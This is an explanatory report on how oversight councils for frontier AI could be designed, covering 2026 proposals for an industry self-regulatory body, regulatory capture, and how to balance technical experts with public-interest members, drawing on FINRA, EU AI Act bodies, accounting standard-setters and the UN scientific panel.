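# Experts and public-interest members on oversight councils for advanced technology

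## What an oversight council is, and what has been proposed for frontier AI

An oversight council is a body of several members that sets, applies or reviews rules for a technology or an industry. Some councils can bind the companies they oversee, while others can only advise. The United States already leaves much of the day-to-day policing of stockbrokers, power grids and futures trading to such bodies. In 2026, companies, officials and legal writers began proposing one for frontier AI, the most capable current AI models. Nearly all the proposals borrow from finance, but they differ on who funds the council, which part of government supervises it, and who sits on it.

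Seats on an oversight council are hard to fill well. A council that doesn't understand the technology will approve what it should stop, or stop what is harmless. But if the only members are people who understand it, they will probably be people who build it, used to build it or hope to build it, and nobody will represent those who live with the results.

### Three kinds of member

An industry member works for the companies under oversight or was chosen by them. An independent technical expert is chosen for knowledge of the technology and has no material financial tie to those companies. A public-interest member represents people whom the technology affects, and may or may not have technical training. Experts and public-interest members together make up the council's independent members. "Independent" means only that a member has no material industry ties. For example, a computer science professor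 who owns no AI shares is independent but was not chosen to represent patients or bank customers.

Suppose a company wants to release a new model next week. In tests, the model has found serious flaws in widely used software and written working attacks that exploit them. The company has trained it to refuse when ordinary users ask for this kind of help, and plans to give security firms a version that doesn't refuse. The council can let the release go ahead or delay it by 60 days.

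An industry member will likely point out that the refusals hold in nearly every attempt, that defenders need the tool too, and that a rival will release an equally capable model within two months anyway. An independent expert may care most about the evidence, including who tried to break the refusals, for how long, and whether a more patient attacker would have succeeded. A public-interest member who has run small hospitals might accept every technical claim and still vote for delay, because small hospitals take months to install software updates and their patients would be harmed if the attack came first. More testing could settle the disagreement over the refusals, but not how much risk a hospital should bear so that security firms get their tool sooner.

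Similar decisions came up in June 2026, when no council existed to make them. US export controls led the AI company Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and its competitor OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. Anthropic negotiated with officials for two and a half weeks, and neither side had a rulebook to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

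### Why regulators need the industry, and how they drift toward it

Regulators rely on industry for its knowledge. According to The National Law Review, the companies that train frontier models may know things about them that regulators and outsiders do not, and a rulebook that prescribed every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. Limits on government pay also make it harder for regulators to hire people with this knowledge. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets agencies pay their civil servants.

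It is also hard to find people who know the field but have never worked in it. The federal office with the most relevant skills is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

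At first, the companies may have to help develop even the tests. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he says he expects the body to develop its early evaluations in consultation with the labs. Only later would it build "held-out" tests, which the labs cannot see in advance and so cannot tune their models to pass.

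This kind of dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, through money, careers, information and shared outlook. A council that guards well against one of these can still be vulnerable to the others.

Funding is the most obvious way for companies to influence their regulator. If they pay for it, they can press for a smaller budget when it annoys them, and its staff will know that. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA, the US brokerage regulator that most of the AI proposals copy, of putting the firms that fund it ahead of the investors it should protect. The concentration of funding probably matters more than the amount. When three companies supply most of a budget, each can do damage by withholding its share. Thomas would therefore raise the money from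 the firms that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer provides much of the budget.

Career incentives influence people more slowly. A staff expert who expects to earn several times as much at an AI company in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody mentions a job. Hiring from a lab raises the same worry, because the new hire may keep the lab's habits, friendships there, and perhaps shares in it. Designers can ban such ties or impose waiting periods, but each ban shrinks the already small pool of eligible people who understand the subject.

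An honest, well-paid council can also reach wrong conclusions because it sees only what the companies show it. Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) contains a mild example. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before a report became final, and the final reports would go to the regulator in confidence. Google has respectable reasons for this, including keeping audits consistent and protecting security findings that an attacker could use. But a council that received only those reports would learn little about problems that the chosen documents don't cover.

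Shared outlook is the hardest to police because conflict-of-interest rules don't cover it. People who trained in the same departments and go to the same conferences tend to agree on which risks are serious and which complaints come from ignorance. An expert with no shares and no job offer can still sincerely share the industry's view of the world. This is the best argument for public-interest members. They help much less with a shortage of information, because they depend on other people's technical knowledge even more than regulators do.

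Capture can also produce strict rules, which large companies may welcome when smaller competitors cannot afford them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had something like this in mind in September, when he told a House committee that regulatory capture by the large labs would stop innovation, as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports. That month, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas sees the danger in the definition of a frontier developer, which determines who bears the cost of the rules and who votes on them, and would therefore leave that definition to the government.

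### How a supervised self-regulatory organization works

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. To contain this dependence on industry, a government agency, called the supervisor, normally approves the rules and can overrule the SRO. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

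When FINRA wants a new rule, such as one on how brokers must handle customer complaints, it drafts the rule and submits it to the SEC, which must approve it before it takes effect. The SEC can also add to, delete from or cancel an SRO's rules, though Thomas notes that it rarely uses its power to edit them. Once in force, the rule binds every member as law would. Brokerages must be members, so they cannot resign to escape it. FINRA checks compliance and punishes breaches itself. A firm that disputes the outcome can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

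The government must approve each rule because, under the US private nondelegation doctrine, a private body cannot make binding rules on its own authority.

A supervisor also gives the industry a motive to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that an SRO left alone would do best to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. Companies will write more if they believe that the government will otherwise write the rules for them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the SRO for the power grid to propose a standard on a particular matter, but it cannot impose consequences for a poor proposal. The SEC can change an SRO's rules itself. Thomas thinks an AI supervisor should have both powers, so that it could demand a rule by a deadline and put its own rule in force if the SRO's response fell short.

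Thomas concedes that an ordinary agency could in theory do all this if Congress let it pay market salaries, charge the industry fees, skip the slower procedures and seat company experts on its committees. But Congress has never given a direct regulator those features, while it has repeatedly combined them in SROs. This argument depends on what American legislators are willing to pass, so it carries less weight in a country whose agencies already charge fees and pay well. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recounts the opposing argument that SROs are opaque private bodies with powers that belong in government, but suggests that the model may still suit AI.

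FINRA's board has industry governors and a narrow majority of "public" governors. According to Thomas, FINRA defines independence as having no material business relationship with an industry member. The label "public" can therefore mislead, because a governor can meet that definition without being required to speak for investors.

### The US proposals of 2026

Thomas had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, before the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI made the idea popular. Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, in a white paper released on June 25 (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). FARO would check labs' safety and security practices before they launched frontier models on the US market. At first it would rely on annual "procedural" audits of whether a company followed its own published safety framework. It would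 audit against common technical standards once those exist. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, a mix Google says would balance safety against innovation and speed to market.

Hassabis published his essay on July 14, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Under his plan, labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed to warrant it. In the essay, Hassabis proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source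 developers, who publish their models for anyone to run. In the interview with Axios, he added that most members should be independent, ideally including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and that industry and government should also have seats.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the body would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan was not public and was still open to change, so that arrangement could have changed in later drafts. It was also unclear how the body would be funded and what the SEC would do. According to the Claims Journal reprint, the plan would give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-driven cyberattacks, a larger role in setting safety standards alongside the AI companies. Of the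 parties the technology affects, banks have the best access to the Treasury.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged that a body of this type could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but said that the institutional form had never been the hard part. Thomas addressed the harder parts on July 30 in the most detailed design of the year. A new agency built out of CAISI would supervise the self-regulatory organization (SRO). The companies would jointly elect the industry governors, making it harder for one firm to push rules that mainly benefit itself. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Because the president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies, Thomas relies on the SRO's board to limit partisan influence.

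OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| Proposal | Funder | Supervisor | Kinds of seat | Status, early December 2026 |
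|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO (June) | Industry | A federal agency, possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Independent directors; industry | White paper only |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Mostly industry | Federal government, agency not named | Independent majority, including technical experts; industry; government; open source | Taken up by the labs in altered form |
| Treasury plan (July) | Undecided | SEC, by Bloomberg's account | Not public | Not adopted; a draft order for a similar body stalled in August |
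| Thomas's SRO (July) | Levy on computing providers | New agency built out of CAISI | Independent governors, ahead by two or three seats; elected industry governors | Published design; full version needs a statute |
| Labs' Standards Authority (September) | Terms not public | None | Not public | In preparation; launch hoped for by year-end or early 2027 |

By the end of August, a draft federal executive order for a public-private body to supervise model releases had stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*; Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House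 then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

The planned Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group has not settled whether the authority should run its own tests, and some of its members doubt that CAISI has the resources to do all the testing frontier models need. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round of assessments. 李 also lists people being discussed for the top posts, including former officials of the Biden and Trump administrations. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises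 CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, so it is weak evidence of who will serve, but it does suggest that few people are qualified. As far as news coverage shows, the authority had not launched by early December.

Without a supervisor, the Standards Authority would lack the part of the FINRA design that most directly limits capture. No agency could reject a weak rule or write a stronger one, and no law would require developers to join. Its founders may still produce useful standards, perhaps faster than any government would. It is less clear that a company would obey a standard that forced it to cancel a product launch, and the labs have not said what enforcement powers the body would have.

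None of the three designs that list their seats reserves one for a public-interest member. Thomas comes closest, with civil-society representatives on a committee that might choose the first independent governors. Independent governors could be consumer advocates or nurses, but nothing in the designs makes that likely. Hassabis has a principled reason for leaving such people out. He wants a technically focused body and treats the economic and philosophical questions AI raises as a separate task, which he agrees should not fall to technologists alone. This division works if deciding whether to release a model is a technical question. But in the case of the model that can attack hospital software, the technical findings do not settle the main disagreement.

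### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House's later list of signatories has SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.) The National Law Review describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers, including cyber and biological ones. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board then receives both sets of findings and makes sure problems get fixed.

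The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency in charge. It does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the results. On December 3, the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the January date, according to the wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

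The accord creates no oversight council. Everyone in its chain of control works for the company, takes fees from it or sits on its board. A second check inside a company is still worth having, and directors will find an auditor's warning harder to ignore if they receive it in writing. The signatories acknowledge that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

### The example council

The example council in this report is a hypothetical body that can delay the release of a frontier AI model. It has 15 votes, five each for industry members, independent technical experts and public-interest members.

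Ten of the council's 15 members are independent, so they outnumber industry by five seats, compared with the two or three that Thomas recommends. A third of the votes go to a kind of member for whom the published 2026 designs reserve no seat. None of those designs recommends an equal three-way split, which is attractive mainly because it is simple to reason about. Suppose this council is considering the company with the hacking-capable model, and the five industry members vote to release it while the five public-interest members vote for the 60-day delay. The five experts would then decide. They have no financial tie to the company, but most of what they know about the model may come from the company's own tests.

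## Deciding whether experts and public members sit on one body or two

The example council puts its experts and public-interest members on the same board. A designer could instead create two bodies, one of experts who establish the facts and one of public representatives who decide what to do about them. This would work less well where questions of fact and questions of what to do can't be fully separated, as is the case for some of the council's decisions.

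### Questions of fact and questions of value

Several of the questions in the vote on the hacking-capable model are factual. Can the model find serious flaws in software without human help? How often do its refusals fail, and how sure are the testers of that figure? Will a rival really release an equally capable model within two months? Independent technical experts are best placed to judge most of the answers, using details from the industry members. Public-interest members know some of the facts too. The person who ran small hospitals, for example, is the council member most likely to know how long such hospitals take to install a software update.

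Even if all 15 members agreed on the facts, that would not settle the dispute over how much risk hospitals should bear, or whether a needless delay is better or worse than an avoidable attack. Technical training gives nobody a better claim to answer these questions. Answering them requires members who can speak for the people who would live with the result.

For now, companies mostly settle both kinds of question themselves. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) describes a case much like the example. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It widened access in July, after the federal government signed off. Every major lab also publishes a safety framework listing the capabilities that would stop a launch.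 Drawing that line requires both technical knowledge and a judgment about how much danger other people should live with.

Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* sets out an American plan that separates the two kinds of question. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would establish what models can do, how strong the evidence is and how to measure risk. Congress or a formal rulemaking would set the risk thresholds, so scientists would not decide how much danger the public should accept. Accredited private testers would test models against those thresholds. But scientists would still choose how to measure risk, and that choice can determine whether a model passes.

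Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get around the model's refusals and succeed three times. The observed rate is 1 in 1,000, but chance may have kept the count low. At the conventional 95% confidence level, three successes are compatible with an expected number as high as 7.75 in 3,000 attempts, so the testers can rule out a true rate above about 2.6 in 1,000. At 99% confidence, the expected number could be as high as 10.05, so they can rule out only rates above about 3.3 in 1,000. If the council delays any model unless testers can rule out a rate above 3 in 1,000, this model passes at 95% confidence but is delayed at 99%.

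Statistical theory doesn't determine which confidence level to use. A stricter level lets fewer dangerous models through but causes more needless delays, so the choice depends on which error is worse, and for whom. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, and it also affects the choice of test. A week of attempts by volunteers reveals little about what a criminal gang could do over months, and attacks on banking software reveal little about the risk to hospitals. Someone has to decide which attackers and which software are worth the testers' time.

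In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative wanted the panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden." But they also suggested that its working group on risk should agree on a definition of risk and offer possible thresholds. Choosing a threshold involves a value judgment. Experts could leave that choice to others by setting out several thresholds and the likely consequences of each. If they recommended only one, they would be making the choice for everyone while appearing to report a scientific finding.

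Experts can therefore do most of the measuring alone, but before testing starts, public-interest members need a say in what to measure and which results would be acceptable.

### One mixed board

On a mixed board, experts and public members hear the same evidence and vote together. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that AI companies need a single body of independent, representative overseers. They say it should be able to bind the company, control its own membership and draw members from many regions and cultures. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post, so they are recommending a model they belong to. That board's work is also easier to share among people of different backgrounds, because its members can read the posts they judge, whereas overseers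 of a frontier model depend on tests that many of them could not repeat.

In *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2023) proposed a mixed group of about 30 members for the EU's law on online platforms. Members would come from independent experts, civil society organizations, national regulators and the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms. They would set the group's priorities together, and the Commission and civil society would share the chair and the secretariat. The largest platforms would have no seats, but the Commission could pay for the group out of the fees it charges them. Because the group would only support the Commission's enforcement, its members would not have to settle their disagreements by a binding vote.

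The main advantage of a single body is that public-interest members can object to a test before it starts. A hospital administrator, for example, could ask why the testers plan to attack only banking software. If public-interest members sat on a separate body, they might learn of that choice only from the finished report, a few days before the technology launches.

On a single body, members without technical training may defer to the experts even on questions of value, if those questions are put in technical language. They may also overrule the experts on technical questions. If the industry members thought the experts' estimate of the failure rate was too high and the public-interest members thought it was too low, together they could reject it by ten votes to five. The experts could partly prevent this by publishing their findings, including any disagreements among them, before all 15 members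 vote on the release. The other ten could then disagree about what to do without being able to change the findings. The experts would still vote on how much risk is acceptable, though their opinion on that question deserves no extra weight.

### Two bodies side by side

The European Union has built the fullest version of the side-by-side arrangement. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. An advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics advises on the Act as a whole. The European Commission appointed both on June 1, 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for general-purpose models, was due to begin enforcement two months later.

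| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Legal maximum of 60, all appointed | No number in the Act; 174 appointed, plus five permanent institutions |
| Eligibility | Expertise in AI or its effects; no job with an AI provider, and no contract with one that could affect independence | Recognized expertise in AI; membership balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests |
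| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, extendable to four |
| Who can start its work | The AI Office, national authorities or the panel itself | For opinions, the Commission or the AI Board of member states |
| Main power | Formal alerts about risky models | A right to be consulted on technical standards |

The panel's alerts are its strongest tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk." The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the whole panel, 31 of its 60 members, must vote for the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from when it considers the file complete to decide whether to act. The AI Office may demand information,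 evaluate the model, take other measures or close the alert without acting.

The panel has less control over its evidence. To see a company's documents, the member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members). The AI Office can then refuse the request if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, only the lead member and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read the documents. Most of the members voting on an alert would therefore have to trust three colleagues' reading of the documents. The rules provide pay only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid.

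If the hacking-capable model were due out in Europe next week, an alert might not be answered until after the launch. The forum would be even less useful, because it need meet only twice a year and, under the European Commission's *Article 67*, it prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. It has more influence at an earlier stage. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Commission must consult the forum when requesting technical standards and when drafting common specifications, which substitute for those standards. Many of the tests and thresholds are chosen in the standards, so this duty gives the forum a say in some of the value judgments that experts might otherwise make alone.

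The two EU bodies differ in their independence from AI companies, not in whether they deal with facts or values. The forum includes industry, while the scientific panel is independent of it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the panel advises on which models carry systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the rules for choosing its members allow for experts on rights and equality. Both bodies require expertise, and a hospital administrator who knew a great deal about patients but little about AI might not qualify for either.

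The forum also started badly. ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil society law, reported that selection finished nine months after applications closed. Its *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) says that, because of the delay, the guidelines on prohibited and high-risk uses of AI lacked structured input from outside groups. The forum was due to hold its first meeting on June 19, according to FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency and one of the forum's five permanent members. In early July the forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure.

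ECNL also counts only 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, as representatives of non-profits, and argues that this falls short of the balance the Act requires. ECNL has a seat on the forum and campaigns for civil society to have a stronger role there. Its count is rough, since trade associations can be non-profits and academics can speak for the public. Even so, commercial interests could dominate a body meant to represent public concerns.

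The scientific panel has been quicker to take up urgent questions. On October 9 it held a special meeting on self-improving AI, how well people can monitor AI models, and incidents in which people lost control of them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The rules don't require the panel to hear from the forum on such subjects, though it can hold public hearings with outside groups if at least three of its members ask.

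Giving public representatives their own body means experts cannot outvote them, which is part of the appeal of the separate watchdogs that reformers have proposed for finance. The drawback is that an official then stands between the two bodies. When their advice conflicts, the official can follow whichever is more convenient, and if one body meets too late, the official hears only from the other.

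### An expert board under a public body

In a third arrangement, experts write the rules and a public body controls who the experts are. International accounting standards, which tell companies how to report their profits and debts, work this way. Gadinis, who has studied them for much of his career, thinks AI should be governed the same way.

According to Gadinis, professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973, and it operated as a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a reform separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. The standard-setters now had to work full-time and cut their ties to firms, and an outside foundation paid them. In 2009 public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, formed a monitoring board. Gadinis describes its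 only power as a veto over appointments to the standard-setting board, though strictly it approves the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standard-setters. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The United States does not, but its own accounting board has a similar design.

The authorities only had to judge whether the people in charge were competent and independent, which is easier than knowing as much about accounting as the accountants did. They could also withhold their recognition, without which the standards would have been worth much less.

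Gadinis's first reason for copying this design is that the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss agency heads, so any new federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. Lawfare agrees that, after the ruling, an independent AI commission is no longer an option. Gadinis also argues that the labs already have most of the necessary procedures. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies cannot supply an outsider to confirm that they followed their own procedures, or a common written standard for that outsider to check against.

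Twelve days after Gadinis's article appeared, the White House accord promised an outside auditor but, as the National Law Review points out, set no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test. An independent board could set those standards without waiting for a new agency.

The public side of the accounting model would be harder to reproduce. If every agency answers to the White House, that includes the SEC and any federal agency given a veto over appointments to an AI board. Internationally, the SEC shares its power with authorities that no American president can dismiss. A purely American board would lack that protection unless courts, states or private bodies also helped make appointments.

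The people at risk are different too. A bad accounting standard mainly harms investors, whom securities regulators exist to protect. A weak standard for hacking-capable models would harm hospital patients, and the accounting arrangement has no seat for anyone who represents them. Giving public-interest members the veto over appointments would help only a little, because they could reject an expert they distrusted but would have no say when the approved experts chose between 95% and 99% confidence.

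A standard-setting board is also slow. Accountants took 36 years to get from a professional association to a monitoring board. Even a faster AI board would write general rules and leave someone else to apply them to each new release.

### The UN panel and the Oxford proposal

The United Nations faced the same choice when it set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It put different kinds of people on one body and limited it to factual work. The panel reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. Its reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it.

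The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 19 women and 21 men come from universities, companies, civil society and technical organizations, with at most two members of any nationality. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who also sits on the EU's scientific panel, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, for three-year terms starting February 12, 2026. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

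Morse and her colleagues had proposed keeping the groups more separate. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none currently employed by or earning significant fees from industry or government, would write the main annual report. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council that met at least three times a year and commented on drafts. A council of 40 member states would approve the experts' appointments and the final text.

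Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford rule would have barred them from the expert committee, though each of its four working groups could have included up to three people with industry ties. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, a weaker safeguard. Ukraine said it abstained from the appointment vote because the expert nominated by Russia was managing a leading state-owned bank.

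The Oxford plan gave experts less protection from governments than the UN panel does. A two-thirds majority of states (27 of 40) could have rewritten the experts' report, whereas the UN panel's findings need no official approval. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argues that the panel has still not shown how it will stay independent of companies or states.

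Civil society would have gained little from its separate council. The council could have added a dissenting footnote to the report only if its members were unanimous, whereas any single government could have added one. On the panel the UN actually appointed, people from civil society help to write the report, and one of them co-chairs the body. Mixing experts and public members is less dangerous there than it would be on the example council, because other scientists can answer a slanted report after it appears, while a slanted vote to release a model is much harder to undo.

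### Which structure to choose

The choice between one body and two should depend mainly on who makes the value judgment, and when. If the council itself decides individual cases, and those decisions depend on how much risk people should bear, experts and public-interest members should sit on one mixed board, because public-interest members on a separate body would have no later chance to make their case. The experts should still publish their findings before the vote.

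If the council only advises, and an official who answers to the public makes the decision, two bodies are usually better. Experts can then report what they found without bargaining over it, and public representatives can disagree without being outvoted. Both bodies need the same evidence at the same time, the right to issue opinions without being asked, and a written reply from the official. The EU's forum can issue opinions only when asked, and a designer copying the EU should change that first.

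An expert board that reports to a public body works well when decisions are frequent and similar enough for written thresholds to settle most of them. The public body should approve the thresholds as well as the board's members, because setting the thresholds involves value judgments that it would otherwise have no say in.

The example council decides on individual releases, sometimes within a week, so it should stay one board. If its votes on models that can hack settle into a pattern after a few years, the members could turn that pattern into a written threshold, leave routine cases to the experts, and convene the full board for models that the threshold does not fit.

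## Defining who counts as an expert and who as a public-interest member

Someone must decide who qualifies for the example council's expert and public-interest seats. Existing laws define a public member in conflicting ways. The term can mean someone who has no ties to the industry, speaks for a particular group of people, or has no professional training in the field.

### Three meanings of "public"

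FINRA defines its public governors by their lack of industry ties. *ARTICLE I DEFINITIONS*, part of FINRA's by-laws, bars them from having material business relationships and excludes industry governors from the public seats. Industry governors include anyone who works for a brokerage, controls one or helps run one as a director, or did so in the past year. A brokerage executive can therefore leave, wait a little over a year and return as a public governor, as long as no material business relationship remains. One governor whose appointment FINRA (2026) announced is the general counsel of a Texas pension fund for teachers, and so works for people with savings to protect, but a retired stockbroker could also meet the definition.

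The EU's financial authorities give more weight to whom a member represents. The stakeholder groups that advise its authorities for banking, insurance, pensions and securities have 30 members each. Thirteen represent financial firms, four are independent academics, and the other 13 represent consumers, other users of financial services, small businesses and the employees of financial firms. A union official who works for a bank could therefore hold one of those last 13 seats, although the bank salary would stop the official from counting as independent on the example council.

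The US Federal Reserve Act combines the two ideas. Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks has nine directors, in three classes of three. Class A directors represent the commercial banks that own the Reserve Bank's stock. Class B and Class C directors represent the public, and those who choose them must consider the interests of agriculture, commerce, industry, services, labor and consumers. No Class B or Class C director may work for a bank or sit on its board, and Class C directors also may not own bank shares.

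In Britain, the authority that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research relies on lay members, people without professional training or experience in the field. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bars people from serving as chair or deputy chair if they have ever been doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or funded research that uses them. Fewer than half of the other members may come from those groups.

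The US regulator of company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has a milder rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires that exactly two of its five members be current or former certified public accountants. If one of them chairs the board, that person must not have practiced for at least five years before joining. This limits the profession's votes, but the other three members must still understand financial disclosures and the duties of accountants.

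At the opposite extreme, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, has only expert seats. By law, all five members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. They may not have a significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or its contractors. An all-expert board makes sense there because the department must answer the board's recommendations but may reject them, so an official who answers to the president decides how much risk to accept, whereas the example council makes that decision itself.

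On the example council, a public-interest member should have no industry ties and should have a record of working for, or being chosen by, people whom frontier AI could harm. The former hospital administrator has such a record. A retired judge might be fair-minded and independent but lack that record, and so would not represent anyone in particular.

The council could reserve three of its five public-interest seats for lay members, who are the least likely to share the industry's outlook, and leave the other two open. Requiring all five members to be lay would be too strict, since it would exclude a computer scientist who had spent ten years working for a disability rights group.

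### What an expert needs to know

The 2026 proposals also differ on expertise. Hassabis would like Turing Award winners on the board, but Thomas considers eminence unnecessary as long as members are fluent in AI. Thomas would look for judgment, political skill and experience of adversarial oversight, which involves questioning people who have reasons to hide things. The member he has in mind is more like an activist investor, who buys into a company and presses its managers to change, than a celebrated academic.

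The disagreement comes partly from what the members would do. On Thomas's board, technical staff would draft the rules, enforcement staff would run the tests and audits, and the governors would approve the rules and settle disputes. For a governor, noticing an evasive answer matters more than knowing how to build a better test. The example council has to judge unfinished evidence about a particular model, sometimes within a week, so it needs more technical expertise than Thomas's board.

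A Turing Award doesn't guarantee that depth. John Hennessy and David Patterson shared one for their work on processor design, which is a different field from attacking a model's refusals. The award doesn't guarantee independence either. The biographical notes of Cuéllar, Dean and Hennessy list Hennessy as chair of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They also list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs a think tank, as a board member of Inflection AI. A selection panel that looked only at reputations might take Hennessy for an independent expert and Cuéllar for a natural public-interest member. Famous people do have an advantage, because companies find them harder to ignore and they need a job less.

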